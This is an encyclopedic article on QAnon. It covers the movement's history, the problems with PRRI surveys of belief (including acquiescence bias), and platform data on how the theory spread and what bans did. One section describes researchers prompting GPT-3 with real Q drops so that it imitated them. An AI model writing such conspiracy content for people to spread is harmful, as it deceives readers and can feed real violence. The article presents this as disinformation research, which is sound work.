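# QAnon and other conspiracy theories in research on AI-enabled disinformation

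## What QAnon is and why disinformation researchers study it

QAnon is a conspiracy theory and political movement that began on an anonymous American message board in October 2017. Its followers believe that a cabal of Satan-worshipping paedophiles, most of them politicians, financiers and entertainers, controls governments and traffics children, and that Donald Trump is leading a secret war against it. They expect the war to end in "the Storm", when the military will arrest thousands of the cabal's members. No evidence supports any of this. The name combines "Q" with "anon", the usual word for a user of an anonymous message board. "Q" is the signature on several thousand short, cryptic posts, which followers call Q drops. Their author claimed to work inside the US government.

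Disinformation researchers took an interest in QAnon partly because it spread from a fringe forum into Congress in a little over three years, almost entirely online. Its founding texts are also short, vague and anonymous, which made imitating Q an obvious experiment when AI systems that could write fluent prose appeared in 2020.

### From Pizzagate to the Capitol

Most of the QAnon plot is older than Q. Believers in Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory from 2016, claimed that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington, and cited supposed code words in leaked emails as proof. According to EBSCO's *QAnon* (2023), one believer broke into the restaurant to investigate and shot at a locked door that he thought led to the basement. The door led to a closet, and the building had no basement. Pizzagate lost some of its following after that,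 but the idea of a worldwide ring run by Democrats survived.

On 28 October 2017 a 4chan user opened a thread titled "Calm before the Storm", a phrase Trump had used that month in a room full of generals. 4chan is an imageboard, a site where people post pictures and text without accounts and where threads disappear after a while. The user claimed "Q level" clearance, a real top-secret clearance at the Department of Energy, and announced that Clinton would soon be arrested, which did not happen. Q soon moved to 8chan, a rival board with even looser rules. 8chan went offline in August 2019 and returned that November as 8kun, and Q returned with it.

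Because posts on the boards soon disappear, followers built archives. In *The Gospel According to Q*, Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2021) collected the drops from six of these sites and treated the 4,949 that appeared on at least five of them as canonical. They note that most followers read Q on the archives and never saw the original threads. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021), a wider count of QAnon websites, lists 29 that stored drops, 23 that sold merchandise or otherwise made money from the theory, and 62 that spread it to countries outside the United States.

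Much of QAnon's attraction was the work of interpreting Q's drops, which hinted at current events and famous names and which followers "decoded" together. After the prediction about Clinton, for example, Q indicated that the suspects were already in custody and that the government was keeping it quiet for fear of unrest. Users of 4chan then found photographs of Clinton and others in long trousers and declared that the trousers hid tracking bracelets. Believers could also excuse failed predictions because they had decided, EBSCO notes, that Q had to post some false information to confuse the "deep state", their name for the officials who supposedly run the government in secret.

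The theory spread to Reddit, YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, which banned QAnon groups and content between 2018 and 2020. At least 25 congressional candidates with direct links to QAnon were on ballots in 2020. When a reporter asked Trump about the movement that August, he said he had "heard that these people love our country", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Boosts Unhinged Conspiracy Slop in Fuming Meltdown*.

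The research project Mapping Militants dates the first QAnon attack to June 2018, when a man attempted an attack near the Hoover Dam and later referred to QAnon in his confession letter. In May 2019 the FBI's Phoenix office warned that such theories would very likely keep driving some people to commit crimes, according to The New Republic's *QAnon Isn't Dead. It Lives in the Heart of the Republican Party*. After Trump lost the 2020 election, believers waited for martial law and mass arrests before Joe Biden's inauguration. On 6 January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol while the Senate was meeting to formalise the result. Five people died, and prosecutors later charged more than 1,500. Many in the crowd wore QAnon clothing or carried its banners, though this is only a rough guide to how many were believers.

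### Silence, return and the quarrel with Trump

Q had already stopped posting by then, with the last drop of the original run coming on 8 December 2020, according to Media Matters' *QAnon community celebrates return of Q after 18-month absence*. When Biden took office and the arrests did not happen, some followers admitted they had been wrong, while others concluded that Biden had been working with Trump all along.

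On 24 June 2022, Q's account posted again on 8kun, asking "Shall we play a game once more?" When a user asked about the long absence, Q replied that "it had to be done this way", according to ADL's *After 18-Month Hiatus, New QAnon Posts Surface*. Daily Dot counted four posts in the first days, none longer than two sentences, and found nothing new in them. Q stopped posting again before the end of the year.

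The movement continued without Q and then fell out with Trump, mainly over Jeffrey Epstein, a financier with ties to Clinton, Trump and other prominent people. Police arrested Epstein in 2019 on sex trafficking charges, and he died in prison soon afterwards. His was the real case closest to the QAnon story, and Q had written about his island. Believers therefore expected Trump's second administration to publish everything the government held on him, but it refused. After weeks of anger on the far right, the Justice Department asked a court on 18 July 2025 to unseal grand jury transcripts. Jipson's *How the QAnon movement entered mainstream politics* describes the request as a response to that frustration. It fell well short of the complete, unredacted files that people were demanding. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former congresswoman and once the best-known QAnon believer in American politics,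 broke with Trump partly over his attempts to stop the release.

Official accounts had begun to use QAnon language. The Labor Department used phrases such as "Trust the plan" at least four times in the first two weeks of January 2026, and QAnon influencers celebrated, as Media Matters' *QAnon community declares vindication as Trump's Labor Department pens multiple posts* (2026) documents. On 22 June Trump signed two executive orders on quantum computing, which Majumdar (2026) reported in *Trump signs new executive orders to boost quantum computing* without mentioning Q. The administration's social media staff played on the letter Q, promoting the orders with QAnon slogans and a mock Q drop. A Defense Department account posted "Where we go one, we go quantum", after the movement's motto "Where we go one, we go all".

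This time the influencers were furious. The Bulwark's *Even QAnon Hates Trump Now* quotes Liz Crokin, a longtime promoter of the theory, complaining that believers had seen their lives destroyed while Trump did nothing. Greene called the posts "Q-slop" and reminded her audience that Trump's 2020 campaign had tried to keep QAnon shirts and signs out of its rallies. Others dug up a 2021 tweet that proposed reopening the asylums for "Q people", written by a White House official who was now posting Q phrases.

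According to The Bulwark, the posts were most likely a joke at somebody's expense. Matthew Hannah, a scholar of rhetoric, wrote two months later in The Conversation's *The long afterlife of QAnon conspiracy theories haunting American politics* that the motive matters less than the effect, and that official use of Q's vocabulary has excited believers and set off new theories. Both may be right about different people. The reporting on either side relies on named influencers with audiences, and it is unclear how ordinary followers took the posts. Some clearly still believe in Q. *The Battle According to Q* (Collmer, 2026), an October 2026 essay for a Catholic magazine, presented the drops as encouragement on the eve of a spiritual battle. The magazine's summary dates the last drop to six years earlier, which leaves out Q's return in 2022.

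### Conspiracy theory, disinformation, language model

A conspiracy theory is a claim, contrary to the accepted account, that two or more people secretly coordinated to bring about an outcome of public interest. The definition is deliberately neutral about whether the claim is true.

Watergate shows that a conspiracy theory can be true. In June 1972, police caught five men inside the offices of the Democratic National Committee in Washington, and the White House denied any part in it. Suppose someone had claimed that summer that President Nixon's aides were buying the burglars' silence and that Nixon himself had agreed to steer the FBI away. That would have been a conspiracy theory, because it alleged that several people were acting secretly on a matter of public interest and it contradicted the official account. It would also have been correct. Nixon's own tapes proved it, and he resigned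 in August 1974. From then on it was the accepted account, so the same claim no longer met the definition.

Pizzagate meets the definition of a conspiracy theory just as Watergate does, but it is false. Only evidence separates the two cases. Tapes confirmed the Watergate cover-up, while the pizzeria in the Pizzagate story lacks the basement where the abuse supposedly happened. Few conspiracy theories turn out to be true, but a chatbot instructed to rebut all of them would have wrongly defended Nixon in 1972. True cases also encourage belief in false ones. The FBI's 2019 bulletin listed the exposure of real conspiracies and cover-ups as something that could make QAnon more dangerous, and the Epstein affair has had roughly that effect.

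Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent. QAnon is hard to classify because it is plainly both. Anyone who posted as Q without access to secrets presumably knew they had none, which makes the posts disinformation. A follower who forwards one of those posts to her sister because she fears for children is spreading misinformation. The text is identical in both cases, so the wording alone is not enough to tell them apart.

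A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, most commonly a chatbot, that is trained on large amounts of text and writes or converses in reply to instructions. In training, the model learns which words tend to follow which. It then continues the text a user supplies, called the prompt. If the prompt contains a few samples in a distinctive style, such as a handful of Q drops, the model usually continues in that style without further training.

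### What made QAnon a test case for AI

Q's prose is unusually incoherent. Papasavva and colleagues ran the drops through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 on various qualities, and 99 per cent of those they tested scored above 0.5 for incoherence. Random posts from the boards where followers gathered scored much lower. Such automatic scores are crude, but the researchers had the same impression when they read the drops. They also found that the drops were not very toxic or threatening, and concluded that the calls for violence came from the people interpreting them.

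QAnon followers expect incoherence and tolerate it, along with contradiction. They have held many beliefs that cannot all be true, and they did not even share one set of Q's posts, known as drops. One popular archive lacked 99 drops that the five others carried. Early language models tended to become incoherent and to state falsehoods confidently. In 2021, researchers quoted in CSET's *The Next QAnon Conspiracy Could Be Created by Robots* pointed out that either fault might expose a fake news report as machine-written, but both pass for style in a Q drop. Later models are far more coherent, so they depend less on readers' tolerance of incoherence.

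Anyone can also add to the story. In 2022, while Q was silent, a former anon named Jacob Creech claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were making biological weapons and that Russia had invaded to deal with them. In *The Void Left by Q*, Bozalka traced the claim through some 90,000 Telegram messages. Posting peaked on 9 March, when Tucker Carlson covered the story on Fox News. Three weeks later, the Russian defence ministry published a diagram linking the laboratories to Hunter Biden and George Soros. A French QAnon group added the European Union and President Macron to the story, while an Italian channel presented it as a matter of national sovereignty. The story grew without a common editor, and AI-generated material can presumably become part of it in the same way.

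Q may have been one person or several. On imageboards, a regular poster can sign with a tripcode, a string that the site generates from a password. Somebody cracked several of Q's passwords in 2018, and in March of that year posters using two rival tripcodes traded insults over which of them was the real Q. Most archives left the quarrel out. Papasavva and colleagues compared posts signed with the five most active tripcodes on measures such as length, punctuation and vocabulary, and found that those signed with the tripcode used after the move to 8kun differed significantly from the rest.

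Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, tried to identify who wrote Q's drops. They trained a classifier on the known writings of thirteen candidates, using sequences of three characters, which capture small habits that a writer seldom controls. They then moved a 1,000-word window through the drops in date order, finding the best-matching candidate at each step. The closest match after the move to 8chan was a man they call Ron W. For the earlier period on 4chan it was Paul F., but only in the larger of their two text collections. The method can only choose among the thirteen candidates. An earlier examination of the photographs Q posted suggested a single camera throughout and mostly one time zone, which would fit one author rather than two.

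If someone else did take over as Q, a large part of the audience stayed. Followers could not verify who Q was and recognized Q only by a signature and a writing style, which Cafiero and Camps describe as almost a literary genre in itself. People may well have impersonated Q successfully before anyone tried it with a language model. Early tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, were a natural next step. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) describes having the model answer questions as a QAnon believer would, and a team at Georgetown University had it write Q drops.

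### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The Georgetown experiment shows only what a model can write. Researchers at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave GPT-3 an instruction and six real drops, and it easily produced new ones in the same style.

According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, it is unclear how potential followers would respond to such text. Ethics rules kept the team from testing the fake drops on QAnon supporters, a restriction one of the researchers thought was right. To find out whether the text persuades anyone, researchers have to measure what people believe before and after they read a message, and compare them with people who read something else.

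Reach is the number of people who encounter a piece of content in ordinary life. A persuasive drop on a board with forty readers has very little reach. When the Labor Department posted "Trust the plan" in January 2026, Q's phrase went out to the department's followers, many of whom may have seen it only as a slogan.

What people believe is harder to measure than any of these. A poll by PRRI, an American institute that studies religion and public opinion, put belief in QAnon's core ideas at 19 per cent, up from 14 per cent in 2021. However, WHYY's *4 years after the Capitol riot, why QAnon hasn't gone away* cautions that nobody really knows how widespread the belief is or ever was. A rise in such a figure also does not show what caused it.

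Whether a machine can write a conspiracy theory and whether people will believe it are separate questions, but an answer to the first is often taken as an answer to the second. The "Grand Conspiracy", a theory that officials and prosecutors plotted for years to destroy Trump, is a recent example of why the distinction matters. It had everything QAnon had in its early days and more: a sprawling plot, many villains, the president's backing, a Justice Department investigation and television hosts to repeat it. Rothschild, in *How Trump's 'Grand Conspiracy' Investigation Failed to Become the New QAnon*, argued in October 2026 that it had nevertheless failed to catch on, and that Trump's own voters cared more about inflation, the war in Iran and Epstein. The article is an opinion column, and it infers indifference from polls about the midterm elections, not from a survey about the theory.

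## Surveys of how many people believe in QAnon

Estimates of how many Americans believe in QAnon range from a small fringe to nearly a quarter of adults, and much of the gap comes from how the survey questions are asked. The high figures come from PRRI, which has asked random samples of American adults about the same three statements since March 2021.

### How PRRI counts believers

Respondents can completely agree, mostly agree, mostly disagree or completely disagree with each of three statements, but they have no "unsure" option. One statement is that Satan-worshipping paedophiles who traffic children around the world control American government, media and finance. Another is that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore "the rightful leaders". The third is that things have gone so far off track that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence".

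In *Understanding QAnon's Connection to American Politics, Religion, and Media Consumption*, PRRI adds up each person's responses to the three statements and uses the total to sort people into three groups. Believers generally agree with the statements, doubters mostly disagree, and rejecters completely disagree with all three.

PRRI's QAnon believers do not have to agree with all three statements. Natalie Jackson, then PRRI's director of research, said in an article from Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, that someone who completely agrees with two statements and somewhat disagrees with the other counts as a believer. Someone who expects a storm and thinks violence may be necessary could therefore count as a believer while mostly disagreeing that Satan-worshipping paedophiles run the government. It is unclear how many such people there are.

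The rule for rejecters is much stricter, so someone who completely disagrees about the paedophiles and the violence, but only mostly disagrees that a storm is coming, is a doubter. About half of American adults are doubters on this scale, but that doesn't mean half the country is wavering about QAnon.

### The figures since 2021

| Survey | Believers | Doubters | Rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 14% | 46% | 40% |
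| July 2021 | 16% | 49% | 35% |
| September 2021 | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| October 2021 | 17% | 49% | 34% |
| March 2022 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Later in 2022 | 17% | 50% | 34% |
| September 2023 | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| March to December 2024 | 19% | 49% | 32% |

PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs and Believers* reports that 16 per cent of the 19,399 people in the four 2021 surveys were QAnon believers. A later chart from PRRI (2023) puts the March 2022 figure at 19 per cent instead of 18, a difference too small to matter.

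The early shift in opinion was mostly towards milder disagreement. PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* breaks down the answers on the coming storm, which changed the most. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the share who completely disagreed fell from 50 to 38 per cent. The share who somewhat agreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent, but the share who completely agreed rose only from 6 to 7 per cent.

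PRRI's *Threats to American Democracy Ahead of an Unprecedented Presidential Election* found that agreement with every statement rose between March 2021 and September 2023, from 20 to 27 per cent for the storm statement, from 15 to 23 per cent for the violence statement and from 15 to 25 per cent for the paedophile statement. Part of that rise had disappeared by 2024. PRRI's *Christian Nationalism Across All 50 States* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22,260 adults during 2024, found that 19 per cent were believers, the latest figure for the whole scale. The only 2025 figure is for the violence statement. PRRI's *Mapping Christian Nationalism Across the 50 States* (2026) found that 17 per cent agreed with it, the same as the year before.

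### Asking about QAnon by name

Political scientists who ask about the movement directly find much less support. In *Who Supports QAnon?*, Enders, Uscinski and colleagues analysed six opinion polls from 2018 to 2020 and described support as "meager". They saw no sign that it was growing, even though more than 80 pro-QAnon candidates sought nominations for Congress in 2020.

Surveys about QAnon often use a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). This measures how much people like the group, not whether they believe its claims. A person could give QAnon a 10 because of the Capitol riot and still think that powerful people traffic children on a vast scale. Something like this seems to be common. Uscinski and Enders (2021), in *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon*, report that most Americans viewed the movement unfavourably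 but also greatly overestimated how much child sex trafficking there is.

Respondents also have to recognise the name to be counted as supporters. Uscinski and Klofstad's *Who supports QAnon?* cites a Pew survey from March 2020 in which three quarters of Americans did not know what QAnon was. Someone who picked up the story of the cabal from a Facebook post about missing children, but had never heard of Q, would not show up as a supporter. Since the Capitol riot, some people who do know the name presumably have a reason to deny sympathy with QAnon.

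So a question that names QAnon probably misses some people who hold its ideas, while PRRI's statements probably catch some who don't. The six polls also ended in 2020, before PRRI's series began in 2021, so the flat trend in the polls does not contradict the rise in PRRI's series. When the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, considered whether conspiracy thinking was rising, Uscinski and Enders' research suggested that such beliefs were fairly rare. That does not settle whether they were rising, because a rare belief can still be spreading.

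### What PRRI's statements pick up

Only the statement about Satan-worshipping paedophiles is distinctive of QAnon. The statement about the storm gives no date, and respondents can take "the rightful leaders" to mean whoever they would like to see in charge. Many people who have never read a Q drop, including some who see Trump as the danger to the country, might agree that patriots may have to use violence.

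Answers to the violence statement seem to depend on who is president. Between 27 and 35 per cent of Republicans agreed with it while Biden was in office, according to PRRI's *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (2025). After Trump returned to the White House, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed, as did 12 per cent of Democrats, up from 7 per cent in March 2021. The increase among Democrats is unlikely to reflect growing belief in QAnon.

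PRRI's full scale also counts as believers some people whose political views seem to conflict with QAnon. Between March 2021 and September 2023, the share of Democrats counted as believers rose from 7 to 14 per cent, although QAnon casts leading Democrats as child traffickers. In the 2021 data, 31 per cent of believers had an unfavourable view of Trump, the theory's hero, and 26 per cent had a favourable view of Biden. Some of these people may hold an unusual version of the theory, but that is not a convincing explanation for nearly a third of the group.

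PRRI points out that its survey statements "do not specifically mention QAnon". When PRRI announced the 2021 results, Jackson said the surveys measured "how many people are open to believing some pretty wild conspiracies". That describes the group better than "QAnon believers", the label used in headlines.

The scale still measures something beyond a tendency to agree with statements. In March 2021, 39 per cent of believers agreed that COVID-19 vaccines contain a surveillance microchip, against 1 per cent of rejecters. This is weaker support than it looks, because people with that tendency would agree with the microchip statement too. Votes are better evidence, because a habit of agreeing is unlikely to produce a large gap in voting by itself. PRRI's *Analyzing the 2024 Presidential Vote* (2024) reports that, among people who voted in 2024, 81 per cent of believers chose Trump and 73 per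 cent of rejecters chose Kamala Harris.

### Acquiescence bias

Acquiescence bias is the tendency of some survey respondents to agree with any statement they are given, out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. It matters most for rare beliefs, because nearly everyone in the sample is a non-believer who might agree by mistake.

Suppose that 5 per cent of adults believe a claim and all of them say so. If 12 per cent of the other adults agree with the claim without believing it, they add 11.4 points. The survey would then show 16.4 per cent agreement, more than three times the true figure, and fewer than a third of the people who agreed would believe the claim. PRRI translated its 16 per cent for 2021 into about 41 million Americans, whereas 5 per cent would be about 13 million.

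If *b* is the share of people who believe and *a* is the share of non-believers who agree anyway, the reported share is *b* + *a*(1 − *b*). The 12 per cent in the example is an illustration, so subtracting it from PRRI's results would be a mistake. If *a* stays the same, reported belief rises only when real belief rises, and by slightly less. For reported belief to increase from 14 to 23 per cent without a rise in real belief, acquiescence would have had to grow, or people would have had to start reading the statements differently.

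Adding up answers to three statements does not solve the problem when agreement always counts towards belief, because someone who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score. A survey could check for this bias by giving half its respondents a reversed statement, such as one denying that any such group controls the government, and comparing the results from the two halves. In the example, the people who agree regardless would count as non-believers, and the estimate from the reversed version would be 5 per cent.

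PRRI acknowledges the risk but argues that its statements are probably less vulnerable to it because they are so extreme, and that its results generally match other estimates. The first argument is reasonable for the statement about Satan-worshipping paedophiles but weaker for the one about the storm. The second argument holds only if the other surveys use a different question format, since surveys with the same format can share the same error.

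Another poll offers PRRI some support. In January 2021 the Survey Center on American Life asked about a QAnon claim and let people answer "unsure". America Magazine reports that 15 per cent agreed, 41 per cent were unsure and 42 per cent rejected it. Two months later, 15 per cent agreed with PRRI's statement about the paedophiles and 82 per cent disagreed. The questions differed, but if most of those who agreed had lacked an opinion, the "unsure" option should have drawn many of them away. It seems instead to have drawn people who would otherwise have disagreed.

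### Who believes, and which media they trust

In March 2021, 23 per cent of Republicans were believers on PRRI's scale, compared with 12 per cent of independents and 7 per cent of Democrats. The gap by education was similar, with 18 per cent of people without a college degree counted as believers, compared with 6 per cent of those with one. Part of that gap could be acquiescence, if people with less schooling are more likely to agree with survey statements in general. Belief varied little by age in the 2021 data.

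Among religious groups in March 2021, white evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Protestants and Mormons were the most likely to believe in QAnon, at 21 or 22 per cent. The Hispanic Protestant figure came from only 113 people, so it could be off by several points in either direction. In 2024, half of the people who most strongly held that America should be a Christian nation believed in QAnon, compared with 6 per cent of those who rejected the idea.

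The news source people trusted most was the strongest predictor of QAnon belief. In March 2021, almost half of those who most trusted far-right television channels such as One America News Network and Newsmax were believers, compared with 20 per cent of those who most trusted Fox News and 5 per cent of those who most trusted the broadcast networks. In PRRI's logistic regression, which controlled for party, ideology, religion and education, the odds of being a believer were nearly nine times as high for people who most trusted far-right channels as for those who most trusted the broadcast networks.

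However, few Americans trust those channels most, so the people who do make up a small share of believers. In the 2021 data, 9 per cent of believers named far-right outlets as their most trusted television news, 19 per cent named Fox News, 34 per cent named mainstream news and 37 per cent trusted no television news. The surveys also do not show whether the channels persuade their viewers or attract people who already believe.

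According to PsyPost's *Scientists uncover a psychological factor that explains support for QAnon*, Enders and Uscinski explain support for QAnon mainly by hostility to the political establishment, which they found predicted support better than left-right ideology. PRRI's results may fit this explanation better than they first appear to, because its model included party and ideology but no direct measure of anti-establishment feeling. Turning away from mainstream news may partly reflect that feeling.

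### Whether the trend says anything about AI

ChatGPT, the first chatbot built on a large language model to reach a mass public, came out in November 2022. The share of QAnon believers in PRRI's surveys rose from 17 per cent in the last survey before its release to 23 per cent in September 2023, but this does not show that chatbots caused the rise. The share fell by four points in 2024, while chatbots were still spreading, and it had also risen between March 2021 and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

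Other events in 2023 could have changed the answers. *Dangers to Democracy* (Pape, 2023) reported growing and openly violent support for Trump after his federal indictment that June, and agreement with PRRI's violence statement peaked three months later. The indictment may not explain the peak either, but it is at least as plausible a cause as chatbots.

A small effect of AI would not show up in these figures. PRRI gives a margin of error of 1.5 points for March 2021 and 0.84 points for 2024, so the change between them has a margin of up to about 1.7 points. If chatbots had led one adult in a hundred, or more than two million people, to believe in QAnon, the surveys could still miss it. They could also miss much larger effects if chatbots talked about as many people out of the theory as into it.

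Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and recording how they use chatbots. Even then, people who already distrust the news might be more likely to discuss their suspicions with a chatbot, which would make it look as if the chatbot had caused beliefs they already held. Randomly assigning people to talk to an AI avoids that problem, but only for the conversations in the experiment.

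In PRRI's surveys, agreement with QAnon's ideas was two percentage points higher in 2024 than in late 2022, so any net rise during the first two years of mass chatbot use was probably small. Chatbots could still have increased belief while something else reduced it.

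## Platform records of how QAnon spread and what removals did

Posts, links, view counts and sign-up dates let researchers follow QAnon from an imageboard to national television and see what happened to the traffic when a company removed the users spreading it. These records don't show whether someone who scrolled past a post believed it. Surveys record what people say they believe, but not where they came across it.

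### From the imageboard to the news

According to Bellingcat's *The Making of QAnon* (2021), Q's first drop was a reply to another anonymous 4chan user's post, which said that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on the morning of 30 October 2017. People other than Q also wrote nearly everything that followed. Papasavva and colleagues collected 10.7 million posts from /qresearch/, the main board for discussing Q on 8chan and 8kun, or more than 2,000 posts for each of the 4,949 drops.

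A drop had to pass through several intermediaries to reach anyone outside the boards. An archive site copied it from the board, and interpreters explained it on YouTube and Reddit. Members of Facebook groups and users of Twitter hashtags shared the explanations, and occasionally a politician or journalist picked one up. This sequence combines studies that each measured a different part of it, and few drops are likely to have gone through every step.

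De Zeeuw, Hagen and colleagues compared mentions of QAnon on the imageboards, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and in the online press during its first year. The theory developed on 4chan and then spread quickly to YouTube and Reddit. OILab, the research group that published a summary of the study, notes that several 4chan moderators promoted the theory elsewhere. The press began to cover QAnon in depth only after Reddit banned the first large QAnon forum, r/CBTS_Stream, in March 2018, and the ban may have contributed to that coverage.

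Banning r/CBTS_Stream also failed to end the discussion on Reddit. Another forum, r/greatawakening, had existed since January but was almost empty. Within seven weeks of the ban it was busier than r/CBTS_Stream had ever been, and by September its activity had reached twice the older forum's peak.

Links to the drop archives first appeared on Reddit during this changeover. Papasavva and colleagues suspect that followers built the archives in response to the ban, although one, qanon.news, dates from December 2017. Most links led at first to qanon.pub and later to qmap.pub, which offered a mobile app, definitions and news. A few people did most of the linking. More than 90 per cent of users who mentioned an archive did so in ten comments or fewer. One account posted over a thousand links, at least six times as many as any other.

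The numbers on Facebook were much larger. In August 2020, The Hill's *Internal Facebook investigation found millions of users involved with QAnon theory* reported that the company had found thousands of QAnon groups and pages with more than 3 million members and followers. The ten largest groups alone had over a million members. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Guardian's own count was more than 4 million, after growth of 34 per cent. Both figures count a person once for each group they belonged to, and it is unclear how much the memberships overlapped, so neither gives the number of people involved.

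It is even harder to estimate how many people were involved from counts of hashtags and slogans, because a single account can post thousands of them. Jared Holt, an extremism researcher at the DFR Lab, co-wrote a study of more than 40 million appearances of QAnon catchphrases between January 2020 and April 2021, which he discussed with Coda Story.

By then politicians were spreading the material too, and Trump was retweeting QAnon accounts before the 2020 election. Stories that left the forums could also come back stronger after news coverage. For example, the story about laboratories in Ukraine peaked on Telegram the day Tucker Carlson covered it. Shared messages far outnumbered original ones, and Bozalka concludes in *The Void Left by Q* that Carlson did more to spread the story than the Kremlin did. He adds that pro-Kremlin websites were rarely shared in a set of 240 million messages from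 Truth Social, Trump's social network. But the argument about Carlson depends on timing, and his segment aired two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when interest in the country was high anyway.

### What Facebook and YouTube recommended

A recommendation system is software that predicts which posts, videos or groups a user will click on and ranks them accordingly. It learns mostly from what that user and others have done. These systems were the first AI to affect how QAnon spread, several years before chatbots.

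In the summer of 2019 Facebook tested its recommendation system with invented users. One of them, "Carol Smith", was a conservative mother from North Carolina who was interested in politics, parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Donald Trump. She had shown no interest in conspiracy theories, but Political Wire's *How Facebook Radicalizes Users* (2021), quoting NBC News, reports that Facebook was recommending QAnon groups to her within two days. The internal write-up, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", covered several new accounts that each followed a few verified or high-quality conservative pages. According to VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, page recommendations turned towards polarising content within a day.

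Carol had not asked for the groups Facebook recommended, so the test is hard to dismiss with the usual defence that such systems give people what they ask for. But it shows only what Facebook offered to a handful of test accounts, which had no real users behind them to be persuaded, and Carol did not join the groups. Measuring how much the recommendations mattered would require the number of real users who received them, joined, and would not have found the groups otherwise.

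Facebook later promised to stop recommending political groups altogether, and Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in October 2020 that it had done so. The Markup (2021) found, using data from its Citizen Browser project, that Facebook was still recommending them. The groups were partisan groups in general, and Facebook had banned QAnon groups by then, so the finding is more useful for judging the company's assurances than for understanding QAnon.

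In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) report a much larger outside audit. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used a classifier to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory. In all, they analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

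Conspiracy videos made up almost 10 per cent of the YouTube recommendations studied at the peak in late 2018. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", and by early June the share had fallen to 3 per cent, before partly rebounding. A second measure, which gives more weight to recommendations attached to popular videos because more people see them, peaked at about 6 per cent. It rose steadily after May 2019, and by the end of the study it was only 40 per cent below its level at the time of the announcement.

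YouTube reported a 70 per cent reduction in the time people spent watching such videos after a recommendation. The audit counted recommendations whether or not anyone clicked on them. Both figures could therefore be right, though only YouTube has the data to check its figure.

Much of the change came from YouTube's treatment of particular channels. Ten channels that had supplied over a fifth of the recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5 per cent. The share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5 per cent to a quarter. Most of these five mixed conspiracy material with ordinary videos.

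QAnon was the most popular theory in a group of political conspiracy videos. This group made up 26 per cent of the conspiracy videos in the data but only 13 per cent of conspiracy video recommendations, so YouTube recommended the average video in the group less often than the average conspiracy video.

About one in five of the videos the classifier flagged were not conspiracy videos, and some of those were debunkings. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each video by the probability that it was a conspiracy video. They could not correct for personal viewing history, because they collected the recommendations without logging in. Someone who already watched QAnon videos would have received more recommendations for them than the audit shows.

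### How much of the audience went looking for it

The argument against blaming recommendations is that most people who spent time on QAnon were already looking for something like it. Faddoul and colleagues partly agree. They found that YouTube no longer steered viewers towards videos more conspiratorial than the one they had just watched, and they describe radicalisation as a serious issue that affects only a fraction of users.

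Engel, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Reddit Participation of Users Who Engage in the QAnon Conspiracy Theories*, identified 13,182 users who had posted in 19 QAnon forums and collected everything they wrote on Reddit over 50 months, about 2.1 million submissions and 10.8 million comments. They focused on 3,506 enthusiasts, who had each made at least five submissions in those forums. Among enthusiasts whose accounts were still open in 2021, 71 per cent had not been active on Reddit in the ten months before the first Q drop. The researchers infer that many came to the site for QAnon. This is plausible, but plenty of people join Reddit in any given year, so a comparison with the users of another new forum would have strengthened the inference.

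About three quarters of the enthusiasts' submissions went to forums sympathetic to QAnon, mainly pro-Trump ones. The researchers sampled 915 of the forums where enthusiasts posted. Of these, 629 had nothing to do with QAnon, but they received only 11 per cent of the submissions. The enthusiasts were rarely abusive when they posted outside sympathetic forums.

Some users from the banned QAnon forums may have had influence outside QAnon, since they helped moderate nine forums with over a million subscribers each, including r/politics. Most of the forums these users moderated, however, had fewer than 100 subscribers. The dataset also included anyone who had made even one submission to a QAnon forum, so a person who posted there to mock the theory would count the same as a believer.

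In the QAnon forums that Papasavva and colleagues studied, 20 per cent of users made over 90 per cent of the comments. This count leaves out people who read without posting, so it doesn't show how many people were exposed to QAnon. When Reddit closed r/greatawakening, the forum had more than 71,000 subscribers, of whom at most about 13,000 had ever submitted anything.

Seeking and recommendation are compatible explanations, because a person has to hear of QAnon before searching for it, and some Facebook users presumably heard of it through a suggested group. Even a small fraction of users can also be many people on services of this size. YouTube had two billion monthly users at the time of the audit, so one in a thousand would be two million.

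### Reddit's ban and the move to Voat

On 12 September 2018 Reddit banned r/greatawakening and the smaller forums around it, and QAnon discussion on the site collapsed. According to Papasavva and colleagues, the only QAnon-related forum in their data that stayed regularly active was r/Qult_Headquarters, whose members debunk the theory. Users of r/conspiracy kept posting links to drops, more often towards the end of the data in 2020, but overall there were far fewer links than before the ban.

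Engel and colleagues compared the 319 days before the ban with the 319 days after it. A third of the enthusiasts with open accounts stopped using Reddit, and 58 per cent of all enthusiasts with open accounts became at least ten times less active.

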